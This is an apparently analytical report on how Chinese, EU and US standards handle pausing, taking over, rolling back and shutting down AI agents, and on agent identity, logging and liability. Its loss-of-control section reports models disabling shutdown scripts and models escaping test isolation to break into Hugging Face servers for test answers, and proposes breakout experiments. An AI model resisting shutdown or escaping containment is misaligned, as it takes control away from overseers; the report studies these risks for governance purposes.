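| Pause | Waits before its next step and keeps its place in the task | Stays sent, though no follow-up goes out | Stays gone, unless the payment is still in a queue |
| Takeover | A person continues the task | The person can correct it or withdraw an offer | The person can call the bank or ask for a refund |
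| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version or state | Stays sent, and the agent may lose its record of it | Stays gone, and restored accounts may show it as unspent |
| Shutdown | Stops running | Stays sent, and the agent can't answer any reply | Stays gone, and scheduled payments may still go out |

Taking over works best because the remaining repairs depend on other people. Under China's Civil Code, a company can usually revoke an offer until the other side accepts it, unless the offer set a deadline for acceptance. A phone call at 2:05 might still cancel the order if the supplier hasn't accepted it yet, but after acceptance the manager has to negotiate.

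Rollback can make matters worse if it restores the agent's memory to its state at 1:55 p.m., because the agent then has no record of the order and may place it again. Software engineers guard against this by giving each order a unique number so that the supplier's system rejects duplicates, but an order sent by ordinary email doesn't have this protection.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't necessarily end its effects or its access. The model behind an agent often runs on a company's servers, while the program that carries out its decisions runs on the user's computer. Closing that program doesn't cancel a payment already scheduled or invalidate the agent's passwords, and it may not stop other agents that this one has started.

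The easiest way to make an action reversible is often to delay it. Since December 2016, China's central bank has required banks to offer next-day transfers as well as instant ones. If the company had allowed its agent to use only next-day transfers, the manager would probably have had hours to cancel the payment rather than none.

### What TC260 asks organisations to prepare

Under clause 6.1(g) of the Application Guide, organisations should plan how people will intervene before building anything. TC260 names one-click takeover (一键接管), version rollback (版本回退) and emergency shutdown (紧急关停), so that people can step in quickly and limit losses in extreme cases. It doesn't mention pausing. Rollback here means returning to an earlier version of the software. That might remove the fault that inflated the order, but it wouldn't cancel the order.

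One click can transfer control immediately, but the person taking over may need several minutes to work out what the agent has done. TC260 sets no time limit for a takeover and doesn't specify what that person should see.

Under clause 6.5(d), which covers systems in operation, organisations should have an emergency plan and, for major incidents, be able to shut the system down or switch quickly to a backup, and to return to an earlier version. The draft puts 应 ("shall") directly before 宜 ("should"), two words that Chinese standards normally use as alternatives. Because the guide is voluntary, this slip matters mainly if a later standard copies the clause.

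For systems that interact with people in physical space, clause 6.5(d) also calls for a stop that a person can easily operate by hand, so that a machine that is out of control can still be stopped. This implies that the stop must work even when the AI doesn't follow instructions. A spoken "stop" that the model has to interpret and act on could fail just when someone needs it, whereas a switch that cuts power to the motors would still work. For a purchasing agent, the nearest equivalent is to cancel its bank access from a separate system. TC260 doesn't extend this provision to agents that exist only in software, although they can also fail to follow instructions.

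Under clause 6.7(b), organisations retiring a system should first move users to a replacement, because an abrupt stop could endanger people, property or society. If a hospital shuts down a faulty scheduling agent, for example, patients will still arrive for their appointments. The backup in clause 6.5(d) lets an organisation stop an agent quickly without interrupting the service, provided that the backup doesn't run on the same faulty model.

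### The emergency response guide

For emergency planning, the Application Guide refers readers to a separate, voluntary practice guide on generative AI services. TC260 consulted on that guide in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. The legal database China Law & Practice dates TC260's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) to 15 September, while MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) puts the release a week later.

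*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that TC260 divides AI emergency work into four phases. Organisations first try to prevent incidents and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, respond when something goes wrong, and finally repair the damage. China's Emergency Response Law uses the same phases for floods and epidemics. TC260 also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

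The guide ranks incidents at four levels of severity. According to MLex, the ranking depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and the seriousness of business losses. TC260 took the guide's ten incident types, which include data leaks and cyberattacks, from GB/T 20986, a general standard on cybersecurity incidents. A hijacked purchasing agent fits this scheme easily. An agent that misreads 1,000 as 10,000 would probably be classed as abnormal behaviour or "other". Monitoring a model's text may not reveal the mistake if the email looks normal.

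Zhang and colleagues think China has done more to require assessments and incident reports than to prevent emergencies. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A stop button is like a fire escape, because people use it after prevention has failed.

### Shutdown in the draft mandatory standard

The planned standard on agent applications could turn some of this advice into law. SESEC lists "anomaly blocking and emergency shutdown" among the technical provisions that WG9 discussed in April 2026. Blocking would presumably stop a single suspicious action, such as a payment to an unknown account, and leave the agent running, while shutdown would end everything the agent is doing.

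The proposal covers agents that can use system or local tools, whether they run on phones, computers and wearables or in the cloud. It gives duties to manufacturers, developers and operators. For a phone assistant, these may be three different companies. The phone maker can withdraw the assistant's permissions, the developer can disable the app and the cloud operator can cut off the model. The drafters will have to decide whether each company needs its own way to shut the assistant down or whether one is enough for all of them.

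According to 宜, the standard is meant to give regulators a legal basis for both testing and market access. A shutdown requirement would therefore keep an agent that fails the test off the market. A useful test would measure how long the agent takes to stop, then check whether any payments, passwords or other agents are still active. Such a test would be much harder to pass than one that only checks whether the screen goes blank.

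### When the machine is faster than the hand

TC260's March 2026 research report on AI-driven industrial robots, by 周 and colleagues, lists emergency stops among the basic physical protections, along with limits on force and range of movement. It also recommends that robots diagnose their own faults and then halt or switch to a safe mode, so that safety does not depend only on a person pressing a stop button.

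周 and colleagues argue that existing fences and stop buttons can't fully protect workers from a robot that makes its own decisions. An older robot repeats a fixed movement, so workers know where the arm will go. An AI-driven arm may accelerate when nobody nearby can predict it, and in a car plant it could crush a worker against a fixture. They describe a delay of milliseconds in which the worker has no protection.

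The delay is much longer if a person has to press the button. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time. Reaching for the button takes even longer. Automatic limits on speed and force therefore have to protect the worker at first, and the button mainly keeps the arm from hitting the worker again.

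Their proposals for future standards include permissions that change with the level of danger and a virtual rehearsal, in which software simulates a movement and predicts its risks. A company could similarly test a purchasing agent's order on a copy of the accounts before any money moves.

### Who may stop an agent

The Application Guide distinguishes between those who build and deploy an AI system (建设部署方), those who run it (运行管理方) and those who use it (访问使用方). Its advice on takeover and shutdown is addressed to organisations, and it doesn't give users their own way to stop the system. The manual stop for machines in clause 6.5(d) is a partial exception, since in practice it has to be within reach of whoever is nearby. The 2021 ethics norms gave people the right to halt an AI system at any time, but the norms aren't binding.

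The Agent Opinions are no clearer about who should be able to stop an agent. In Geopolitechs' translation, clause 2 calls for tools that help with "discovering, intervening in, blocking, and recovering from non-compliant agent behavior". Clause 10 adds joint review and interception by people and machines. Neither clause assigns these powers to the user or the operator. Because clause 2 refers only to "non-compliant" behavior, it may also not cover a mistake that breaks no rule, such as ordering too many boxes.

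Users and operators need different powers. The office manager should be able to stop one purchase immediately without asking the software company, which can't see that a customer ordered the wrong quantity. The company should be able to stop every copy of the agent if it discovers that attackers can redirect payments, even though many customers would prefer to keep working, because one customer can't see an attack on thousands of others.

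Regulators act more slowly. Recall under clause 11 of the Agent Opinions depends on other laws. Under Article 21 of the binding 2023 measures on generative AI, authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Such an order works best against a service that runs on the company's own servers. An order against the maker of an open-source agent wouldn't stop copies that people already run at home.

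### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act is more specific about who can stop a system. The provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Like the rest of Article 14(4), this duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it does not apply before December 2027.

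The meaning of "safe state" depends on what the agent is doing. For a robot arm holding an engine block, it may mean that the arm brakes and keeps its grip, because cutting all power could drop the load. For a recruitment agent halfway through sending 300 rejection emails, it could mean that the remaining emails stay unsent and the recruiter can see which applicants have already been sent one. TC260's guide has no equally general requirement for a safe state.

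The Chinese draft goes further than the EU's AI Act on backups and rollback. Article 15(4) of the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to make a system robust, and the Act doesn't specifically require a return to an earlier version. The two texts are similar on machines that resist control. Recital 73 of the Act calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", although a recital creates no duty.

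The Act also assigns powers to stop at three levels:

- The deployer's staff can interrupt the system under Article 14, and under Article 26(5) the deployer must suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act (Article 20).
- National authorities can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall (Article 79).

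A job applicant who suspects that the agent is biased has none of these powers and can only complain.

### US rules on shutting systems down

No general US federal law requires private companies to build a stop button into an AI agent. For federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 calls for a fail-safe and also requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that can't meet the minimum practices, unless the agency has a waiver. Item MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is a closer match to a stop button. It covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't perform as intended, and who is responsible for using them.

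California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

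The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also covers loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct a system or shut it down. Zhang and colleagues see China, the EU and the US states converging on written safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They are converging on what developers must plan and disclose, so a company could meet SB 53's reporting deadline while the agent it reported was still running.

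### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as requiring only that a person or another outside agent can intervene. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, divides controllability into parts that engineers can design and test. The specification is voluntary and ranks below a full international standard.

The specification treats a system as moving between states, such as running, paused or stopped. A controller has to be able to observe the current state and trigger a change to another. The specification also covers the transfer of control from one controller to another, including the cost of the transfer and what happens if uncertainty arises during it. It describes how to verify and validate that the controls work.

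For the packaging order, taking over includes the minutes the manager spends reading the agent's emails before calling the supplier. During the transfer, the manager may also be unsure whether the payment went through, because the bank's system hasn't yet confirmed it. If the manager assumes that it failed and pays again, the takeover doubles the loss. "One-click takeover" in clause 6.1(g) covers the click, but not the reading time, the uncertainty about the payment or the risk of paying twice.

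China's standards administration is a voting member of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI responsible for TS 8200. ISO doesn't name drafters in its documents, so readers can't tell from the text how much of it Chinese experts wrote. TC260 didn't list TS 8200 as a source for the Application Guide, whose bibliography includes four other ISO/IEC documents on AI. The drafters of the mandatory standard could still borrow from it, which would give Chinese and European laboratories a shared vocabulary for testing human takeover.

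### Do limits on money and computing power keep agents stoppable?

All these measures assume that a person can still stop the agent. Many Chinese experts think this will remain true, according to Geopolitechs, which doesn't name them. They argue that people decide how much computing power an agent gets, how much it can spend and which systems it can enter, and that people can shut it down. In their view, American stories about agents that trade online and acquire their own resources assume unlimited resources and permissions.

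The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. If the office manager gives the agent a prepaid account with 80,000 yuan in it and no credit, the agent can't spend more than that, even if it misbehaves and tries to order more boxes.

However, a ceiling limits harm only when causing it takes money or computing power. An email that reveals a trade secret costs almost nothing to send. Permissions can prevent it, but software enforces them, and software has flaws. At an internet security conference covered in 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that Anthropic's Mythos model finds such flaws a hundred times faster than before, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Zhou sells protection against such threats, which is a reason for some caution about his figures, but cheaper attacks do make any permission system harder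 to rely on.

Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, argued more broadly at the same event that once agents make their own decisions, the danger extends beyond technical faults to out-of-control decisions (决策失控) with unpredictable results. Zhao considers this a fundamental challenge to controllability because it comes from the agent itself. Zhao says it also weakens identity-based security, since an agent that signs a contract with its user's login looks like the user. Zhao's remedies are fairly conventional and include research, certification and stricter management of high-risk agents.

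### The case for taking loss of control seriously

TC260's experts are more worried than the people Geopolitechs describes. Framework 3.0 cites models that disabled shutdown scripts and questions whether people can still interrupt AI. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, which is responsible for the draft agent standard, and directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or release, so intervention may come before the model is used in an agent.

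This side's strongest evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (2026) describes it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi. In Zhong's account, OpenAI models had no direct internet access during a hacking test, but they found security flaws, got online and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test material. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers, and reports that OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented cybersecurity incident.

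Zhong argues that checking each of an agent's steps doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route that its designers never imagined. Zhong also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but Zhong still treats loss of control as a real risk.

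The models' isolation from the internet failed, and it was exactly the kind of limit on permissions that the sceptics rely on. Their partial answer is that OpenAI's researchers had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and that breaking into a server is very different from surviving without the developer's computers.

The most authoritative warning is Qing Yuan's essay on global governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which appeared in Qiushi's print edition on 16 November 2026. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations, and might even threaten human survival. Qing's main reason is that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and their future abilities are hard to predict with traditional assessments.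 If so, limits that work on current models may not work on next year's.

Qing gives no examples of the signs and doesn't explain how a model would defeat a shutdown. Most of the essay is about other problems, such as export controls and poor countries' lack of computing power. It proposes better safety testing, early warning, emergency response and firm red lines, but no specific way to stop an agent.

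How much the essay reveals about policy is uncertain. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of comparable authority has warned of existential risk in stronger terms. The post also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Its columnist thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart.

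### What evidence would separate the two sides

When a model edits its own shutdown script, it shows that the model may resist being shut down and that someone left the script where the model could edit it. Sceptics would reply that the switch should be kept where the model can't change it. More such cases won't settle the dispute, because the sceptics' claim is about whether limits outside the model hold when it does resist.

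A better experiment would give a capable agent a task it can't finish within its limits. A separate system would enforce its computing quota, budget and permissions, and a person would stop it partway through. The researchers would count how often the agent obtained extra money, computing power or access, and check whether anything kept running after the stop. They would need models that are good at hacking, since a weak model's failure to escape proves little.

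Even if no agent broke out in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (3 ÷ 300, a rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence). That might be tolerable for buying boxes but not for running a power grid. If an operator cut off everything under their control and even one agent kept operating on resources it had acquired, that would refute the claim that such limits always work.

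To test Qing's argument about change, researchers would need to run each new generation of models against the same limits. If the breakout rate stayed near zero while the models became much better at hacking, the sceptics' confidence would look justified. If the rate rose with each generation, a company could no longer treat last year's successful shutdown test as evidence that its new agent will stop.

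## How an agent's identity and actions are recorded

A faulty agent is much easier to stop if its owner can identify it. Suppose the packaging company runs three agents that all send email from the same purchasing address, and one mistakenly orders 10,000 boxes from the supplier. The mail server shows only the address, so the manager may switch off the wrong agent while the faulty one keeps ordering.

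The manager also needs to know who gave the agent the task and what it had permission to do. The agent exceeded its instructions if the manager authorised 1,000 boxes, but if the manager typed an extra zero, the agent did what it was told and replacing it would not fix the problem.

### The GB/Z 185-2026 series

China's most detailed work on agent identity is GB/Z 185-2026, the guidance series on connecting agents. It has seven parts, as listed by both the standards administration and MIIT, although 马 counted eight. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that Zhu Meina of the standards administration said at a press conference on 26 June 2026 that the series was meant to fix weak traceability and identity management, as well as agents' inability to work together.

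The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes the overall architecture in Part 1 as five “domains”. One is for users, who start tasks and receive results, and another is for the agents. A third, the management service, handles identities and credentials. A fourth, the interconnection service, helps agents find each other and routes their messages. The last gives access to tools and outside resources.

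If the manufacturer and the supplier both used agents that followed the series, the order for boxes might go like this:

1. **Registration (Parts 2 and 3).** The manufacturer applies to an identity registration service provider. The provider verifies the purchasing agent, opens an account, allocates a code that belongs to this agent alone, and issues credentials that the agent can use to prove its identity.
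2. **Description (Part 4).** The supplier's sales agent, which has its own code, publishes what it can do, such as quoting prices and taking orders.
3. **Discovery (Part 5).** The purchasing agent searches for agents that sell packaging and finds the supplier's.
4. **Authentication (Part 3).** Each agent checks the other's identity before they interact. The result determines what each may access.
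5. **Interaction (Part 6).** The two agents negotiate directly. Part 6 also covers groups of agents and mixtures of the two arrangements.
6. **Tool call (Part 7).** The purchasing agent calls the bank's payment tool, using a standard process and data format.
7. **Log.** The manufacturer, the supplier and the bank each record what happened. The ministry promises traceability but describes no logging step, so this one is an assumption about what sensible companies would do.

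The manufacturer's log entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:02 p.m. | The company's server |
| Acting agent | Code of the purchasing agent | Registration |
| Other party | Code of the supplier's sales agent | Authentication |
| Person behind the task | The office manager | The company's login system |
| Permission | Packaging, up to 80,000 yuan, expires Friday | The company's record of authorisations |
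| Action | Order for 10,000 boxes at 8 yuan each | The message sent |
| Result | Supplier accepted, payment made | Supplier and bank |

The identity codes fill only two of the seven rows. The manufacturer has to fill in the rows for the person and the permission from its own systems, and those are the rows that would show whether the agent or the manager made the mistake.

### What an identity code can prove

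A valid code shows which agent's credentials someone used, but not that the agent was behaving normally, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can also use its credentials.

Defining what counts as one agent is also hard. If a software company sells the same purchasing agent to 10,000 customers, a single code for the product would lead an investigator to the company but not to the customer. A separate code for each copy would solve that, but an agent may also start helpers that exist for only a few minutes. The ministry says each code corresponds to exactly one agent, which does not settle whether each helper needs its own.

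The registration provider can also suspend, reactivate or revoke an agent's identity. Suspension and revocation are another way to stop an agent from outside, since other agents should refuse to deal with it once they learn its credentials are invalid. The agent could still order boxes by ordinary email.

The series is voluntary for now and not yet widely used. State television reported in July that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes in the first batch, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). But the standards administration plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot users have tested them and given enough feedback. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may then need a Chinese code. The administration also wants standards on auditing agents, though it hasn't made clear whether those would be mandatory.

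### Registries and behaviour records in the Agent Opinions

Clause 4 of the Agent Opinions makes the identity codes part of a larger plan for registering agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, the agencies want to explore registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents and publish what each agent can do. The platforms would also support inquiries about an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates.

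Such a platform would help the supplier check who is behind an unfamiliar purchasing agent before accepting a large order, but it wouldn't show the agent's past actions.

Clause 7 covers behaviour. It suggests using blockchain and related technologies to build "verifiable and traceable mechanisms for agent behavior" in key applications, but doesn't say which applications are key. In a blockchain, each entry includes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it:

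fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. If somebody later edits the order from 10,000 boxes to 1,000, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. A company can chain the entries of an ordinary log in the same way. With a blockchain, several parties also hold copies, so one company can't recalculate the whole chain without the others noticing.

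The fingerprints protect an entry only once it is in the log. If the agent writes its own log and falsely records that the manager approved 10,000 boxes, the chain will preserve the false entry. Separate software that sees the agent's tool calls should therefore write the log.

Permanent records can also conflict with privacy law, because the GDPR and China's Personal Information Protection Law both let people have their data deleted in some cases. A common compromise is to store only hashes (digital fingerprints) of the records on the blockchain and keep the personal data elsewhere, where the company can delete it.

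### Controls that follow data into memory

An agent's long-term memory is also a kind of record, although people rarely read it. Suppose a supplier sends the purchasing agent an email marked confidential, saying it would accept 7 yuan a box. The agent saves a one-line summary without the confidential marking, along with a vector, a list of numbers that software uses to find text with a similar meaning. A week later, while negotiating with a rival supplier, the agent finds the 7 yuan figure in its memory.

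The standard on agents' data processing, proposed in TC260's data security group (WG8), would close this gap. According to SESEC, it would apply the same security requirements to summaries, vectors and tags as to the original data, and would require every memory entry to carry the compliance status of the data it came from. Software would check the agent's authority when it retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory. In the example, the check on retrieval should block the 7 yuan figure before the rival hears it.

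The rule is harder to apply when a summary draws on many sources. If an agent writes one sentence about market prices from 19 public documents and one confidential email, the safest choice is to give it the strictest label. But after a few months of labeling this way, much of the agent's memory could be off limits, and staff would be tempted to switch the control off. SESEC doesn't report how the drafters would handle mixed sources.

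WG8's proposal also calls for agents to pass on as little context as possible, so that other systems don't see whole session histories. This is good for privacy, but no single log will fully record a task involving several companies. An investigator would have to match entries from each company's log, and shared identity codes would be most useful for this.

### What the EU requires companies to log

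Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act doesn't require a national code for each agent, and it lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 12(3), these logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and which people verified the result. Inspectors can use the names to check whether two people confirmed the match, as Article 14(5) requires. An agent that sorts job applications is also high-risk, but Article 12 doesn't require its log to name the recruiter who reviewed a rejection.

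Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them, but both duties apply only "to the extent" that the logs are under their control. If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep, so its contract should give it access to the provider's logs.

Both articles require logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. In France, for example, a job applicant has five years to bring a discrimination claim. If the employer deleted the log after six months, neither side could use it as evidence in a later claim.

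These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and they don't cover the purchasing agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The United States is approaching the subject through voluntary standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents on 17 February 2026. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) describes support for industry-led standards, work on open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity. The programme's stated aims include secure agents that work across systems and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so national competition is part of both the American and Chinese projects.

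*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the same month, is the most useful document for oversight. It proposes a project that would link each agent to a specific user and each action to the agent that took it. Access systems would also have to distinguish agents from people. Anyone reading the packaging company's log could then tell whether the manager or an agent using the manager's login had taken an action.

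Booth and colleagues ask for advice on problems that the Chinese texts also face:

- whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task
- how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action
- how to make logs of actions and intent tamper-proof, and tie them to a person's authorisation
- how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources

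The last question goes beyond WG8's rule, at least as SESEC describes it. A list of delivery dates and a list of factory addresses may each be harmless, but a thief with both could work out when a warehouse will be full. Passing labels from the originals to a summary of both wouldn't restrict the summary, because neither original was restricted.

Unlike the GB/Z series, the NIST project would rely mainly on standards that companies already use. One is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with a temporary digital pass (a token) instead of the user's password. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover how the manufacturer controls its purchasing agent, but not how the supplier decides whether to trust that agent, which the GB/Z series addresses directly.

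The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used some of them in an August blog post, which argues that many of the identity problems with agents have troubled computer systems for decades. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These matter for records because someone who steals an agent's token can have their own actions logged as the agent's. A further post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

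NIST has not yet produced the practical guide that the project is meant to deliver. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), provides a summary of the comments and still lists the project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use in place of "AI".) Separately, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed subjects for tailored security controls.

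Federal agencies already have general logging rules in the SP 800-53 catalogue. It calls for audit records that show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or programs involved. These requirements are close to the contents of the log entry for the packaging order, but they include no specific field for the permission behind the action.

### One log format, different readers

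A company could probably use one log format for all three systems. The field that identifies the agent can hold a Chinese identity code in China and a different identifier in the US, while the time, action and result can be recorded the same way everywhere. The minimum storage periods in China and the EU are also similar. China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months since 2017, although these logs may show only that an agent connected to a server, and not the instruction that led it to do so. The planned mandatory standard for agents would add its own rules on keeping logs, but SESEC doesn't specify for how long.

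The rules on who may read the log differ much more:

| | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | At least six months for network logs | At least six months for high-risk AI | No general minimum for companies; a 2021 White House memorandum set 30 months for most federal security logs |
| AI regulator | Depends on the law it is enforcing | Can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request (AI Act, Article 21) | No general AI regulator |
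| Police and security services | Companies must assist lawful investigations; the Data Security Law requires "strict approval procedures" but not a court order | Mostly national law | Usually a warrant for stored messages; often a subpoena for other business records |
| Person in the log | May consult and copy their personal information | May obtain their personal data under the GDPR | Depends on the state; Californians can request data from larger businesses |

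Article 78 of the EU AI Act also requires regulators to protect confidential information they obtain from companies, including trade secrets. The office manager's company would care about this because an agent's log can reveal the company's prices, suppliers and negotiating limits.

The rights in the bottom row cover personal data, so a rejected job applicant could see the data that the agent held about them, but perhaps not the rest of the log, such as how it ranked the other candidates. Another WG8 proposal in China, on protecting the personal information of AI users, would let users query and export their data. As described, it would help the agent's users more than the people affected by its decisions.

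### Could a national registry of agents serve surveillance?

A unique code for every agent makes it easier to trace a fraud, or a user who asks an agent to collect complaints about an official. In *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, Cao (2026) cites state television's description of a unified identity framework for all AI agents. CAC, which led the Agent Opinions, also polices online content, so critics have good reason to ask who could search such a system.

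Clause 4 lists information about agents and their makers, but not users' names, their instructions or a history of each agent's actions. As worded, the platform would resemble a company register. The EU will also have a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it public, although it will list systems rather than every working copy. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has also called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government has no unified system for them across its agencies.

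But a registry can help investigators identify an agent's user faster, even if it doesn't hold users' names or other sensitive data. An investigator who finds an agent's code in a website's log could look up the company behind the agent in the registry, then ask the company whose account gave the instruction. Chinese law requires many online services to verify their users' real identities, so the account will often lead to a named person.

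Authentication could also create a record of which agents deal with each other and when. If agents contact the registration provider every time they check each other's credentials, the provider learns this even if it never sees a message. Agents could avoid this by checking the digital signature on a credential themselves and regularly downloading a list of revoked credentials. The ministry's explanation doesn't specify which method the series uses.

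Clause 4 doesn't specify who may make inquiries, whether an official needs a reason, or whether anyone records the search. General Chinese law sets some limits. The Personal Information Protection Law confines state bodies to what their legal duties require, and the Data Security Law requires police and security services to follow approval procedures. Neither law requires an independent court to approve each search. The texts don't show that China is building the registry for surveillance, but they contain few specific barriers to using it that way. The obvious time to add some would be the planned move from voluntary to mandatory identity codes, because until then a company that distrusts the system can decline to register.

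## Who answers when an agent causes harm

A log can show that the office manager approved an order for 10,000 boxes, but it doesn't determine who must pay for the 9,000 the company didn't want. The supplier will bill the company, the company may blame the software vendor, and the vendor may answer that the manager approved the order.

Companies have duties before any harm occurs, such as putting someone in charge of safety. Afterwards, somebody may owe the victim compensation. A regulator or criminal court may also impose a penalty, but fines go to the state rather than the victim. TC260 has written mainly about companies' duties. The main Chinese guidance on compensation is a court document from September 2026.

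### Duties before harm

Under clause 6.1(h) of the Application Guide, an organisation should name a "first responsible person" (第一责任人) for the safety of an AI application and assign responsibilities for every stage from planning to retirement. It should also record key operations and decisions, such as its choice of model, data sources and form of deployment, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a major incident. If the packaging company chose a cheap model that often misreads numbers, the record would show that choice, but TC260 doesn't require the company to record its reasons.

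TC260 doesn't specify in its guide how senior the "first responsible person" should be. In China's Work Safety Law, the phrase means the head of the business. If organisations read the guide the same way, they will name the managing director rather than the office manager who approves the agent's orders.

Annex E adds a fourth party, data suppliers, to the guide's builders, operators and users. Its term for builders, 建设部署方, literally means "building and deploying party", so it is easy to confuse with the EU's "deployer". The annex doesn't divide blame among the four parties. But under clauses 6.1(d) and (e), builders and operators need a safety rating, on a five-level scale, at least as high as the application's risk grade. An organisation should improve or replace a partner that falls short.

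All of this is voluntary, but the ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other bodies released on 2 April 2026 go further. According to AI Safety in China, universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the regulators deleted that phrase from Article 9. The measures are a trial version (试行), according to the official title that the law firm Merits & Tree lists in *人工智能月刊* (2026).

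Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. China's general measures on science ethics, in force since December 2023, require one for three kinds of AI development:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

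The draft AI measures used the same three categories, and AI Safety in China found only minor changes in the final text, so the categories very probably still apply. A hospital agent that adjusts drug doses by itself would need the second review. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't, however much money it can spend. A company may pay an outside service centre to do either review, but Article 11 bars the same centre from doing both for one project.

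### When a Chinese court requires fault

The Supreme People's Court published its 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, and it took effect the same day. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026) calls it the court's first policy document devoted to such cases. The opinion guides judges in applying existing statutes. As the lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but it carries considerable authority in practice.

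Under Article 3 of the court's opinion, whoever causes harm with AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute clearly provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young, according to Zhao. The basis of liability determines who has to prove what:

| Basis of liability | Where it applies | What the injured person must prove | How the other side can escape liability |
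|---|---|---|---|
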